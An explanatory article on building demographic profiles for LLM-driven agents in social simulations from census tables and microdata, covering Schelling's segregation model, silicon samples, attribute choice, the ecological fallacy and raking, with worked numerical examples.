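# Using census data to give LLM agents demographic profiles in social simulations

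## What a simulated population is and where the census comes in

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which social patterns result from the actions and interactions of many individual agents, which may represent drivers, traders, voters or households. Researchers build such models of epidemics, housing and markets because it is often easier to write a plausible rule for one participant than an equation for the whole system. In recent years, a growing number of researchers have used a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make the agents' decisions. They then have to tell the model what kind of person each agent represents. For a simulated city, the census is the obvious record of who lives there.

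### Schelling's board

The classic agent-based model can be run by hand. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, scattered 138 counters of two kinds, stars and zeros, at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, which left 70 squares empty. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it. If at least half of them are of its own kind, the counter stays. If not, it moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds. Each move can break the condition for counters near the old square or the new one, so the player keeps going round the board until no counter needs to move.

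At the start, the average zero's neighbours were 53% zeros and the average star's were 46% stars, about what chance would produce, and 43 counters were discontent. By the end of one game, the average zero's neighbours were five-sixths zeros and the average star's were four-fifths stars. The number of counters with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. The rules required far less separation than this, since a checkerboard pattern, with the two kinds mixed everywhere, would have left no counter discontent.

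The amount of sorting depended heavily on the threshold, the minimum share of a counter's neighbours that had to be like it. At a threshold of about one-third, sorting was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. At one-half, there were more than four like neighbours for every unlike one, and most of the increase came between 35% and 50%.

Schelling left out organised discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he granted that his own subject, unorganised individual choice, might rank only third in importance behind them. The board shows that a mechanism can work, but it doesn't establish the history of any American city.

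### Why the agents have to differ

In that first game, all counters of the same kind follow the same rule. Schelling's second model let tolerance vary from person to person, because which mixtures can last in a neighbourhood depends on how tolerance is distributed among the residents as well as on its average.

A hypothetical street of 101 households shows why. One household leaves for a job elsewhere, and each of the others will leave once the total number of departures reaches its own limit. If every limit is 50, nobody else leaves. If the limits instead run 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, the average is still about 50, but the first departure prompts the household with a limit of 1 to leave, the second prompts the household with a limit of 2, and so on until the street is empty. A modeller who had the right average but assumed every limit was the same would wrongly predict that the other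 hundred households would stay.

Economists have often modeled a single "representative agent", an idea that Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, trace to the "average man" of the nineteenth-century statistician Adolphe Quetelet. Agent-based market models replace this agent with traders who differ from one another. Kertész and colleagues credit these models with showing that bubbles and bursts of volatility can arise from interactions among the traders, without an outside shock of the same shape.

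Before language models, modellers either set the differences between agents by hand or derived them from survey data with a regression. Schelling set them by hand in a game where one group of agents was nearly twice as demanding about its neighbours as the other. With a regression, a modeller could take a survey that recorded who had moved house, along with each person's age, income and rent, and fit an equation that turned those attributes into a probability of moving. A random draw using each agent's probability then determined whether it moved. Anyone could read the coefficients, and the draw kept two agents with identical attributes from always acting alike. But such an equation covers only the decision the survey asked about. To simulate how agents respond to a new tax or a rumour of a school closing, the modeller needs a new survey or a guess.

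### When a language model makes the decision

An LLM agent is a simulated person whose decisions come from prompting a large language model. At each step, the program writes a short prompt containing a profile (the description of the person, which many papers call a persona), the situation and the permitted actions. The profile might describe a 34-year-old nurse who rents a flat and earns $58,000, the situation might be that three of her eight neighbours on a grid share her background, and the choice might be to stay or to move. The program then converts the model's reply into an action. Many systems add more components, and the survey *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) divides the typical agent into four parts: profile, memory, planning and action.

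Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocioVerse2*, describe a simulation as B = f(P, E), where behaviour B results when a decision procedure f acts on a population P in an environment E. Each term can be changed separately, so an LLM can replace Schelling's rule as f while the rest of the simulation stays the same. The researchers made this swap in ten classical models, including Schelling's, and scored each run from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the rules' average result. New runs of the rules scored 0.911, because chance alone makes runs differ. Three LLMs scored between 0.885 and 0.900. In Schelling's model, LLM agents that received only the neighbour counts were all satisfied by step 12, following the same course as agents using the rule. When the prompt also described moving costs and a person's patience, the city reached the same segregated state at step 18.

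Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* and used an LLM for only one agent. It read its neighbours' self-descriptions ("Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful") and counted the ones that suited an agent fond of blue, or of red. The share of contented agents followed the same curve as before, but this is weak evidence of equivalence because one agent among roughly 320 could hardly have changed the curve whatever it did. The difference in running time is more informative. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the ordinary rule and 8,917 seconds with the one LLM agent. The smallest of the four LLMs they tried also failed the reading task, consistently giving the wrong count for a message as simple as "The sky is beautiful."

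Both studies measured the LLM against Schelling's rule. They show that an LLM can follow a known rule well enough to replace it, but leave open whether it decides as people do. When the rule is already known, replacing it with an LLM only slows the simulation. LLMs are attractive for decisions that have no known rule, because a prompt can describe any person in any situation and the model will return an answer without a survey on the subject.

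This makes the profile much more important. Coefficients no longer make a renter differ from an owner, so any difference between them depends largely on how the model responds to the words describing each. Without those words, the model may have no basis for making them differ. In the Schelling-style simulation in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), the agents within each run were all alike. The researchers listed this as a limitation and proposed using real demographic data to address it.

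### Two early experiments

Researchers were supplying those words from real records before ChatGPT was released. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned each respondent's answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, into a first-person backstory with lines such as "Racially, I am white. I am male." They had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for..." and called the result a silicon sample. Averaged over the 2016 respondents, GPT-3 gave a 0.432 probability of a vote for Trump, compared with 0.477 among the respondents themselves.

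The reasoning behind the method still organises the field. The text that trained GPT-3 over-represents some kinds of people, so its unprompted opinions describe no population anyone wants to study. Argyle and colleagues therefore separated two quantities. Write B for a person's background and V for the vote. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. P(B), the share of people with each background, can come from a good survey. The language model has to supply only P(V | B), how people with a given background vote. These silicon respondents never met one another, though. Each answered its questions alone.

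In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) placed 25 invented characters in Smallville, a village in the style of the game The Sims, and used ChatGPT to run them. The researchers wrote a one-paragraph description of each character. John Lin, for example, keeps the pharmacy, loves his family and knows the couple next door. A stored record of events let the characters remember and plan. The best-known episode began with one instruction, that the café owner Isabella wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the characters passed the invitation on to one another, and five characters came to the party at the right time. In earlier games, a designer would have had to script all of this.

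Park and colleagues wanted to create believable characters, and Smallville does not represent a real town. The work that followed combined the two lines of research. Zhang and colleagues report that it included one platform with 10,000 agents in a realistic city and another that matched its population to census totals.

### What a census publishes

To simulate a city with agents, a researcher needs a synthetic population, which is a list of invented people or households whose statistics match those of the real population. In the United States, the census data used to build one comes in two forms, and each lacks information that the other provides.

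The first is a set of tables for small areas, usually census tracts, which are subdivisions of counties. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Geographic Terms and Concepts* gives a tract's normal size as 1,200 to 8,000 people, with an optimum of 4,000. The Bureau publishes counts of each tract's residents by age, race, income band and other attributes, but mostly for only one or two attributes at a time.

The second is microdata, anonymised records of individual people and homes. The main American source is the American Community Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau runs continuously between the ten-yearly censuses. The public files hold about two-thirds of the responses, according to the Bureau's *Understanding and Using the American Community Survey Public Use Microdata Sample Files* (2021). One year's file covers about 1% of the population. A record keeps a person's answers together, so a researcher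 can see that the same woman is 71, widowed, Hispanic and a homeowner. It doesn't include her neighbourhood, since the smallest area the Bureau identifies in these files has roughly 100,000 people, about as many as 25 tracts.

Statisticians call the shares of one attribute taken alone its marginal distribution, and the shares of every combination of attributes the joint distribution. In this invented tract the inner cells are the joint distribution of age and income, and the totals at the edges are the two marginal distributions:

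| | Lower income | Higher income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40% | 10% | **50%** |
| 40 and over | 10% | 40% | **50%** |
| Total | **50%** | **50%** | **100%** |

If a researcher has only the totals and draws each agent's age and income separately, each inner cell will hold about 25% of the agents. The totals will still be correct, but the simulated tract will have two and a half times as many well-off young people and poor older people as it should. Tract tables mostly supply totals, while microdata supply the inner cells for a much larger area. Researchers combine the two, commonly by a rescaling method called raking.

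### The right people and the right behaviour

Under Argyle and colleagues' formula, a simulation can go wrong in two separate ways. The composition of the simulated population, P(B), may be wrong because it lacks the right people in the right combinations and places. The model may also get behaviour, P(V | B), wrong by making those people act differently from how such people really act.

Either alone can make a result wrong. Suppose 60% of a town rents and 40% owns, and that 30% of renters and 80% of owners oppose a new development. Opposition in the town is then 50%. A simulation that reproduces each group's opinions perfectly but contains equal numbers of renters and owners will give 55%. This mistake is fairly easy to find, because the proportions can be checked against official statistics, and fairly easy to fix.

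A failure of behaviour is harder to see, as the silicon samples of Argyle and colleagues show. Their composition was as good as it could be, with one simulated respondent for each real one, built from that person's own answers. For the 2020 election, GPT-3's choice matched the real vote for 89% of all respondents and 97% of strong partisans, but only 53% of pure independents, who lean to neither party. That is little better than chance, and the correlation between independents' simulated and real votes was 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The researchers describe independents as the one exception in their results and note that political scientists also find them hard to predict. They aimed to match patterns within groups, not individual votes. Still, a correlation near zero means the backstories did not help GPT-3 tell which independents would vote which way, and better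 sampling could not have changed that. The backstories also included party and ideology, which the US census does not ask about, so a profile made from census attributes alone would give a model less information.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, but critics still make the same complaint about LLMs. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) grants that LLMs are excellent at some kinds of prediction and that silicon samples can match each demographic group's average survey answers, but he objects that the simulated members of a group all respond the same way. He is unsure whether the models or the questions are to blame. Either way, the damage to an agent-based model is the same, because its population is like the street of 101 households with every limit set to 50.

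A realistic final pattern also doesn't show whether the behaviour is right. In another of Schelling's games, each counter needed three of its own kind on the eight squares around it, regardless of how many of the other kind were there. By the end, 38% of the counters had no neighbours of the other kind, compared with about 40% in the game where at least half of each counter's neighbours had to be of its own kind. Someone who saw only the finished boards would have had no good way to tell which rule had produced which.

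## Choosing the population, the area and the attributes

Before estimating P(B) accurately, a researcher has to define B by choosing whose behaviour to simulate, in which area, and which attributes to record for each person. Checks against official statistics rarely expose a bad choice, because a simulated population can match the census perfectly on attributes that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

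### Who decides, and where

The behaviour being simulated usually determines what each agent should represent. *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines who reports flu symptoms to the health authorities, so each agent is one person. In Zhang and colleagues' Chicago segregation model, agents choose where to live, and they are households because families mostly move together.

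A person's own income can differ widely from their household's. A student may earn $6,000 from a part-time job and live with parents who earn $180,000. Her own income is a better indicator of whether she can afford to miss a shift, and the household's is a better indicator of whether she has a spare room to isolate in. The Census Bureau publishes both figures. A profile that gives only "income: $6,000" doesn't specify which one it is, so the model may interpret it as either.

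The choice of area also needs thought. The Chicago model covers the city's 781 census tracts, while the flu simulation covers the downtown areas of San Francisco and Atlanta. A census counts people where they live, so a population built from downtown tracts leaves out people who commute in for work. Leaving them out may matter little when simulating whether people report symptoms, but it matters a good deal when simulating who infects whom. Tracts with few residents also cause problems. Khaokaew and colleagues found odd mixes of residents in parts of San Francisco and Atlanta, which they attributed to such tracts.

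### Attributes of people and attributes of places

Unlike age and education, which describe a person, population density and racial composition describe a place, and researchers have to compute them from counts. For example, *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) uses census block groups, which are subdivisions of tracts. It defines density as total population divided by land area, and measures the mix of incomes by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of households in each income band. Entropy is zero if every household is in the same band and highest if households are spread evenly across the bands. Two neighbourhoods with the same median income can have very different entropy.

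A simulation can use a place attribute in several ways. A tract's density or population can determine how many agents live there, and Khaokaew and colleagues allocate agents in proportion to each tract's real population. In the Schelling model that Blando and colleagues used, "density" is the probability that a square starts out occupied.

Density can also affect how often agents meet. In the flu simulation, infection passes between agents who share a location, so crowding can spread the disease even if no prompt mentions it. AgentSociety, a city simulator described in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026), uses the density of destinations rather than residents to choose where agents go. Each candidate destination gets the weight ρ/d², where d is its distance from the agent and ρ is the density of shops, cafés and other destinations in the surrounding ring. A café 1 km away in a ring with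 10 destinations per square kilometre has a weight of 10, and so does a café 2 km away in a ring with 40.

The remaining route is to describe the place in the prompt. An example prompt in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) places the person in a capital city and gives the town size as 100,000 to 500,000. The template in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) has slots for urbanicity, settlement type and population size. The flu prompt describes San Francisco as having "strong healthcare infrastructure and high vaccination rates". This is risky because it hints at the kind of health behaviour the simulation should predict. Using several routes at once also makes the result harder to interpret. If density raises the number of contacts and the prompt also mentions crowding, agents may catch more flu and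 become more cautious. Both effects could be real, but a single run can't separate them.

A simulation can use a tract's racial composition as a target when generating agents, or as information to give them. In the first case, if a tract is 60% Black, the program gives each new agent there a 60% chance of being Black, and the agent never needs to see the figure. In a simulation of Chicago that takes the second approach, households receive their tract's racial composition along with information about its safety, schools and transport, and the composition changes as other households move.

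Zhang and colleagues tested how much the racial information in the prompt mattered. They moved 15% of households at random, let the agents relocate, and tracked the dissimilarity index, which is the share of either group that would have to change tract for both groups to be spread across tracts in the same way. In a 218-tract part of the city, the Black–White index rose by 0.110 with the full prompt, back towards the real pattern, but fell by 0.033 with a race-blind prompt, so the direction of the change depended on the racial information. However, the researchers also gave the model a preferred share of own-group neighbours for each type of household, taken from published studies. The test is therefore good evidence that the prompt affects the result, but much weaker evidence that an LLM can predict how Chicagoans choose a home.

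### The ecological fallacy

Because tract figures are easy to obtain, a simulation's designer may mistakenly treat them as facts about each resident. For example, a program might write "You earn $40,000" into every profile in a tract where the median income is $40,000. Statisticians call this inference from a group's figures to its members the ecological fallacy.

The standard demonstration uses the 1930 US census. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, calculated the same correlations for individual people aged ten and over, for the 48 states, and for the Census Bureau's nine large regional divisions:

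| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For race, the area figures have the right sign but are far too large. His counts show that about 16% of Black people and 3% of white people were illiterate, so the great majority of both groups could read. For foreign birth, the sign is wrong. About 10% of immigrants and 3% of native-born people were illiterate, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. A modeller with only the state figures would have made immigrant agents more literate than native-born ones.

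The cause is that a state's percentages of immigrants and of illiterate people are marginal totals, which do not fix the joint distribution. Robinson gave the relation as

rₑ = k₁r − k₂r_w,

where rₑ is the correlation between areas, r the correlation across all individuals, and r_w the average correlation among individuals within an area. The weights k₁ and k₂ depend on how strongly the two attributes cluster by area. He also showed why merging small areas into larger ones usually strengthens the area correlation, as it did between states and divisions. Tracts should therefore mislead less than states, but they can still mislead.

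With an LLM, the fallacy can recur even when the profile is correct. If a renter who earns $90,000 lives in a tract where a third of households are poor, the model may answer as though the renter were poor. A researcher can check for this by varying only the sentence about the neighbourhood and seeing whether the answers change by a plausible amount.

A simulation may still need place attributes as well as individual ones, because where people live can affect what they do. Public-health researchers at Harvard later reanalysed the 1930 data and, as Harvard Medical School reported, did not dispute the calculation but criticised an overemphasis on individual-level data. In a simulation that uses both kinds of attribute, individual attributes belong to the agents and place attributes to the areas where they live.

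### How fine the categories should be

Coarse categories can remove the distinction that matters most. According to the flu prompt, almost everyone who dies of the disease is over 75, but the profile gives age only as under or over 50. The model therefore gets identical prompts for a 52-year-old and an 85-year-old whose other attributes match, and cannot treat them differently. Age explained only 0.3% of the variation in the simulated reporting rates, perhaps partly because of the age bands chosen.

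The flu simulation's race groups are White, Black, Asian and Other. The Census Bureau has long recorded Hispanic origin in a separate question, so Hispanic residents are counted within these four groups and the simulation can't produce separate results for them. Zhang and colleagues made Hispanic households their own group, which let them compare Hispanic–White segregation in their model with the 2010 census value of 0.608.

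Grouping income into two bands, as the flu simulation does by splitting it at $70,000, loses information in the same way. Suppose a rent rise drives out 40% of households that earn under $30,000 and 10% of those that earn between $30,000 and $70,000. A model with one band for everybody under $70,000 can at best apply the average, which is 25% if the two groups are the same size. The city total is then right, so the error is visible only when the results are mapped by tract. A tract made up entirely of the poorer group loses 25% of its households instead of 40%, and a tract made up entirely of the other group loses 25% instead of 10%.

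Every added band increases the number of possible profiles and leaves fewer real people who match each one. *GenWorld* (2026), which describes a simulation of the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima, calls this a trade-off between fidelity and tractability. When its program has no stored behaviour for a combination of attributes, it may have to use a coarser category or a cautious default. It makes sense to use finer categories where behaviour is likely to change, such as at retirement age or the income limit for a benefit, and broader ones elsewhere.

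### Whether the attributes predict anything

An accurate attribute doesn't help the model if it has no bearing on the decision. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) used regression to measure how much of the variation in people's ratings of texts could be explained by their recorded attributes. It covered ten datasets, with ratings of, for instance, how toxic a tweet was or how polite an email was. The regression gave each text its own baseline, so a tweet that everyone found offensive did not count as a difference between people. The attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, and less than 10% in nine of the ten datasets. For the 2012 US presidential vote, attributes explained 72% of the variation, but these included political attitudes and behaviour that no census records.

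Hu and Collier then gave LLMs the same kind of information and asked them to predict answers to 21 questions from an election survey. One of the best models of the time recovered 81% of the variation that the regression could explain. Where the regression explained less than 10%, the models often recovered none. Those models are obsolete, but the regressions measure how well the attributes predict people's answers, and a newer model can't extract information that a profile doesn't contain. The regressions were simple and ignored interactions between attributes, so the attributes may predict answers somewhat better than the regressions suggest. Hu and Collier recommended running a regression like this before paying for a large simulation, which is still good advice.

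The answer also depends on the outcome being predicted. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), a model predicted employees' job satisfaction from their profiles better than a baseline, but could not reliably predict their stress.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of choosing five attributes for each survey question, two of which ask an LLM to choose. The comparison used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six LLMs. Choosing the attributes that correlated most with people's real answers, or that mattered most in a statistical model of those answers, brought the simulated distribution closer to the real one than either LLM method did. The LLMs' choices also varied between runs, and even the most consistent model, Llama 3.3 70B, chose the same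 top attribute in only 58% of them.

In Fröhling and colleagues' study, profiles chosen by any of the six methods did better than no profile. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found that demographic profiles gave no clear overall gain on a US survey and worsened results in many cases. The two studies measured different things, but a likely reason for the disagreement is that Fröhling and colleagues chose afresh for every question from hundreds of survey variables, including attitudes, whereas census data offers far fewer variables.

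A model may rely too heavily on an attribute that is a strong predictor. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the real variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. Removing the dominant attributes only partly solves the problem. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), withholding the three strongest attributes cut the variation that profiles explained by about half, but the models then relied heavily on a few of the remaining attributes.

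### Borrowing traits from published research

For many decisions, the best predictors are attitudes and habits of mind that a census does not record. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to use published studies to choose such traits and give each agent a value for them.

The researchers first built a database. GPT-5.2 identified 11,638 empirical studies of people among well-cited articles from leading social science journals. From each title and abstract, it extracted the variables and any links between them, for example that people who perceive a higher risk have a stronger intention to get vaccinated. Most abstracts give only the direction of a link, so GPT-5.2 estimated the missing strengths, as well as a rough shape for each variable's distribution. Part of this "empirical" base therefore comes from a language model. Two people checked 100 papers in full and judged 91%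 of the links at least partly supported.

For a new task, the program scores every study by how similar its abstract is to the research question, with a small bonus for keywords. An LLM rates the top 100 for relevance, and only the best 20 are used. The LLM then merges variables with nearly the same meaning, and the program joins them into a three-layer graph. Demographics lead to latent traits (characteristics that aren't directly observed), which lead to the outcome. Each link's weight is the number of extracted findings that support it.

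The program ranks each trait by the total weight of the links from demographics to the trait and from the trait to the outcome, and keeps the top three. This favours traits that researchers study often, since ten findings of a weak effect count for more than two findings of a strong one.

Each agent then needs values for the three traits. The program starts from a real person's demographic record and uses a Gaussian copula, a way of drawing random values that are correlated with one another even though each follows a distribution of its own shape:

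u ~ N(0, Σ),  zⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹(Φ(uⱼ)).

The method draws normally distributed numbers u, whose correlations Σ come from the strengths of the links. The function Φ turns each number into a percentile, and Fⱼ⁻¹ looks up the value of trait j at that percentile. For example, a draw of 1.0 is the 84th percentile, so the agent scores higher on that trait than 84% of the population. The agent's demographics affect the draws, so if the graph links education to reflective thinking, graduates will tend to draw higher values for it. None of this needs an LLM call per person, and 1,000 profiles cost about 16 cents, compared with $8.52 for LLM-written life stories.

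Ye and colleagues tested the profiles against real respondents on three tasks: the ability to tell real headlines from fake ones, support for income redistribution, and software developers' attitudes to AI tools. One baseline used the same demographics alone, another added an invented life story, and the third added three traits that an LLM chose and scored. Each cell below gives MetaPersona's result, then the best baseline's.

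| Task and measure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: average error on a 0–1 scale (lower is better) | 0.216 / 0.257 | 0.171 / 0.192 | 0.192 / 0.217 |
| Redistribution: average error on a 1–5 scale (lower is better) | 0.832 / 0.812 | 0.863 / 0.881 | 0.972 / 0.988 |
| AI tools: agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (higher is better) | 0.320 / 0.073 | 0.308 / 0.066 | 0.402 / 0.089 |

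The added traits greatly improve the results on attitudes to AI tools. Among real developers, seniority is almost uncorrelated with these attitudes (0.041). With demographics alone, the correlation was 0.455 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.582 for DeepSeek-V3.2. With the added traits, it fell to 0.075 and 0.134. On redistribution, the differences are small, and with GPT-5.2 the method did not come first on any of the four measures.

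The main result is less impressive than it looks. Real people who score well on a test of reflective thinking are better at spotting fake headlines, with a correlation of 0.313. The correlation was similar for GPT-5.2's agents (0.293) but almost absent for those of DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.052) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.021). Errors still fell for these two models, largely because the baseline agents had been too good at the test. Claude's agents scored at least 0.149 above real people on average with the baselines, and 0.034 above with the new profiles. The traits seem to have lowered the agents' scores overall, but not for the right agents.

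The program generated the traits from demographics and chance, so they contain no new facts about any individual respondent. Any improvement must have come from how the models used the demographics they already had. The demographics in these tests came from the surveys themselves, and each agent answered alone, so the method remains unproven for a census-based city in which agents affect one another.

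### A procedure for choosing attributes

1. Write down the decision in one sentence, including who makes it. Use that to choose between people and households, and between personal and household income.
2. Fix the area and the year. List the people who matter to the outcome but live elsewhere, such as commuters.
3. Find a survey that recorded the behaviour, or something close to it, along with attributes that the census also has. Fit a regression. If it explains less than about a tenth of the variation, don't expect the profile to do much, and look for a better predictor before adding more demographics.
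4. Put the attributes that predict the behaviour into the prompt. Others can stay in the population file, because a researcher can report results by race without showing race to the model, a separation that Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, apply to survey records.
5. Place category boundaries where the behaviour is likely to change, then rerun a small version with finer bands and compare the maps as well as the totals.
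6. Decide whether each place attribute sets the number of agents, their contacts or their race, or appears in the prompt. If it does more than one of these, switch them off one at a time.

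## Building the population from census tables

Once a researcher has chosen an area and a set of attributes, a program has to turn the published totals into a list of individual agents. For example, a hypothetical census tract might have 1,000 adults, with totals of 600 Black and 400 White adults, and 500 low-income and 500 high-income adults. From these totals alone, the number of low-income Black adults could be anywhere from 100 to 500. Methods of building a population differ mainly in how they determine such combined counts.

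| Method | Data it needs | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Draw each attribute separately | Tract totals | Loses every link between attributes |
| Copy whole microdata records | Anonymised records from a wider area | Gives every tract the make-up of the wider area |
| Rake a microdata table to the tract's totals | Both of these | Assumes that the wider area's links hold in the tract |
| Select people from a large pool of real users | Totals, plus a pool with known or inferred attributes | Wrong labels, and groups that rarely appear in the pool |

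### Drawing each attribute separately

The simplest program gives each agent a 60% chance of being Black and, in a separate draw, a 50% chance of having a low income. On average, this produces 300 Black and 200 White adults with low incomes, and the same numbers with high incomes. As in the earlier example of age and income, both totals are correct, but the combinations are wrong if the two attributes are related.

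In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 104 agents and asked them whether they would help, donate or volunteer. They drew each agent's sex, age, marital status, education and income independently, using shares from Chinese national statistics. A 22-year-old agent therefore has the same 6.3% chance of being widowed as a 75-year-old. Occupation depends on age, since everyone under 21 is a student and everyone over 60 is retired. Income depends on neither age nor occupation, so on average a fifth of students and a fifth of doctors are in the top income group.

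One of the three sample profiles is an unemployed 33-year-old woman with an upper-middle income, and another is a self-employed 39-year-old man with the same income level and only a primary education. Such people exist, so a rule against impossible profiles wouldn't exclude them, but they are probably much too common in this population.

The prompts also present yearly incomes as monthly ones, from ¥9,215 for the poorest fifth to ¥95,055 for the richest. All five amounts match the average yearly disposable incomes per head in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* for 2023. At ¥9,215 a month, an agent in the poorest group would get about ¥110,600 a year, which is more than the richest fifth really had. Each prompt also names the agent's income group, which still correctly indicates who is relatively poor. The error probably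 matters most in the experiment on unfair burdens, where a rule forces agents to donate a fixed sum, because the donation is only a twelfth of the share of income it should be.

Separate draws can also create people who can't exist, such as a married six-year-old. A program can discard these people and draw again, but that changes the share of agents in each group. Suppose 20% of a town's residents are children and 50% of all residents are married. Separate draws make 10% of the agents married children. After the program replaces them, only about 11% of the agents are children and about 44% are married.

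### Writing the links in by hand

A modeller who knows that two attributes go together can write the link into the program. For latent traits, Ye and colleagues did this with a copula. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, used fixed multipliers in a simulation of theft, assault and the sex trade in four unnamed countries. Their chance of drug use is

P(drug use) = r₀ × s × a / 1.3225,

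where r₀ is the country's overall rate, s is 1.3 for men and 1 for women, and a is 1.75 for people aged 25 or under and 1 for everyone else. In "Country A", where r₀ is 25%, this gives 19% for older women, 25% for older men, 33% for young women and 43% for young men. The divisor keeps the average close to the national rate. Exposure to gangs is 1.5 times as likely for men as for women, but age has no effect on it, so a man of 64 is as likely to have been involved with a gang as a man of 18. The multipliers rest on data from Country A, and the program applies them to all four countries.

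This improves on separate draws, but only for the links the program includes. The program gives every agent in Country A the same 95.9% chance of having a job, whatever their age, education or drug use. That omission matters a great deal for the published theft results. Every simulated thief in Country A was a drug user, and the theft rate was 18.27% among unemployed agents but 0.39% among those with jobs. Together, these figures imply that unemployed drug users, about 1% of the agents, committed about two-thirds of the thefts.

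The program calculates the size of that small group by multiplying two probabilities as if they were unrelated. If drug use were twice as common among the unemployed as the program assumes, and each group behaved as before, the simulated theft rate would rise from about 1.1% to about 1.9%. With one of their two models, Wang and colleagues got 1.16%, close to a real rate of 1.35%. Part of that match may be luck, since it depends on a joint distribution that they did not take from data.

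Multipliers also make the results harder to interpret. Men and young people commit more crime in the simulation, as they do in reality, and Wang and colleagues count this in its favour. But the program had already made men 1.3 times as likely as women to use drugs, and only drug users stole. The men's theft rate was 1.7 times the women's, so the multiplier alone could explain a good part of the difference.

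### Copying whole records

With microdata, the modeller doesn't have to specify how every attribute relates to the others. The program copies whole records chosen at random, so each agent's age, job, income and marital status come from the same real person. The modeller doesn't need rules to exclude impossible combinations, such as a married six-year-old, because the records don't contain them.

Copying records from the wider area loses the differences between tracts. Suppose that in the area around the invented tract, every 100 records contain 35 Black adults with low incomes, 15 Black adults with high incomes, 15 White adults with low incomes and 35 White adults with high incomes. A program that copies 1,000 of them will get about 350, 150, 150 and 350. The copied population matches the wider area's relationship between race and income, but it is about half Black, when the tract should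 be 60% Black. Every other tract in the area gets the same mix, which removes the segregation that a researcher might want to study.

One remedy is to keep copying whole records but choose them more carefully. *Quantitative Comparison of Population Synthesis Techniques* (Han, Islam et al., 2025) compares five methods, two of which do this. Both start from a random selection of records and try swapping one for another. Hill climbing keeps a swap only if it brings the totals closer to the official ones, so it can get stuck when no single swap helps. Simulated annealing gets around this by sometimes accepting a swap that moves the totals further away, though less often as the search goes on. Such searches take a lot of computing, which limits them to fairly small populations.

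### Raking, with numbers

Raking starts with the microdata table and rescales it until it fits the tract's totals.

| Number of adults | Black, low income | Black, high income | White, low income | White, high income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microdata, scaled to 1,000 | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 |
| After the first race adjustment | 420 | 180 | 120 | 280 |
| After the first income adjustment | 389 | 196 | 111 | 304 |
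| Final raked table | 395 | 205 | 105 | 295 |
| Separate draws, for comparison | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 |

The microdata table has 500 Black adults where the tract has 600, so the program multiplies both Black cells by 1.2. It multiplies both White cells by 0.8 to bring 500 down to 400. The race totals now match the tract, but 540 people have low incomes and 460 have high ones, where the tract has 500 of each. The program therefore multiplies the low-income cells by 500/540 and the high-income cells by 500/460. That fixes income but leaves about 585 Black adults, so the program adjusts the race totals again, with a smaller correction. After a few rounds the numbers stop changing.

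If the raked table is correct, separate draws leave the tract with 95 too few low-income Black adults and 95 too few high-income White adults. Altogether 190 of the 1,000 people, or 19%, are in the wrong cell. Statisticians call this share the total variation distance.

Raking changes the totals but preserves the odds ratio. In the microdata, the odds of having a low income are 35 to 15 for Black adults and 15 to 35 for White adults, and dividing the first pair by the second gives 5.44. In terms of the four cells, this is

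(Black low × White high) / (Black high × White low).

Multiplying both Black cells by 1.2 multiplies the numerator and the denominator of the odds ratio by 1.2, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Every other row or column adjustment cancels in the same way, so the final table has the same odds ratio as the microdata.

The word "raking" in a methods section means little unless the reader knows what table the researchers started from. If they put the same number in every cell, the odds ratio is 1, and raking returns the same table as drawing each attribute separately.

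An odds ratio taken from 100,000 people may be quite wrong for a tract of 1,000. A tract beside a university, for example, might have Black professionals in the houses and White students in the flats. The true table might be 240 Black adults with low incomes and 360 with high ones, and 260 White adults with low incomes and 140 with high ones. All four totals are the same as before, so raking would still give 395, 205, 105 and 295, in the same order, which puts 31% of the people in the wrong cell. Drawing race and income separately would misplace only 12%.

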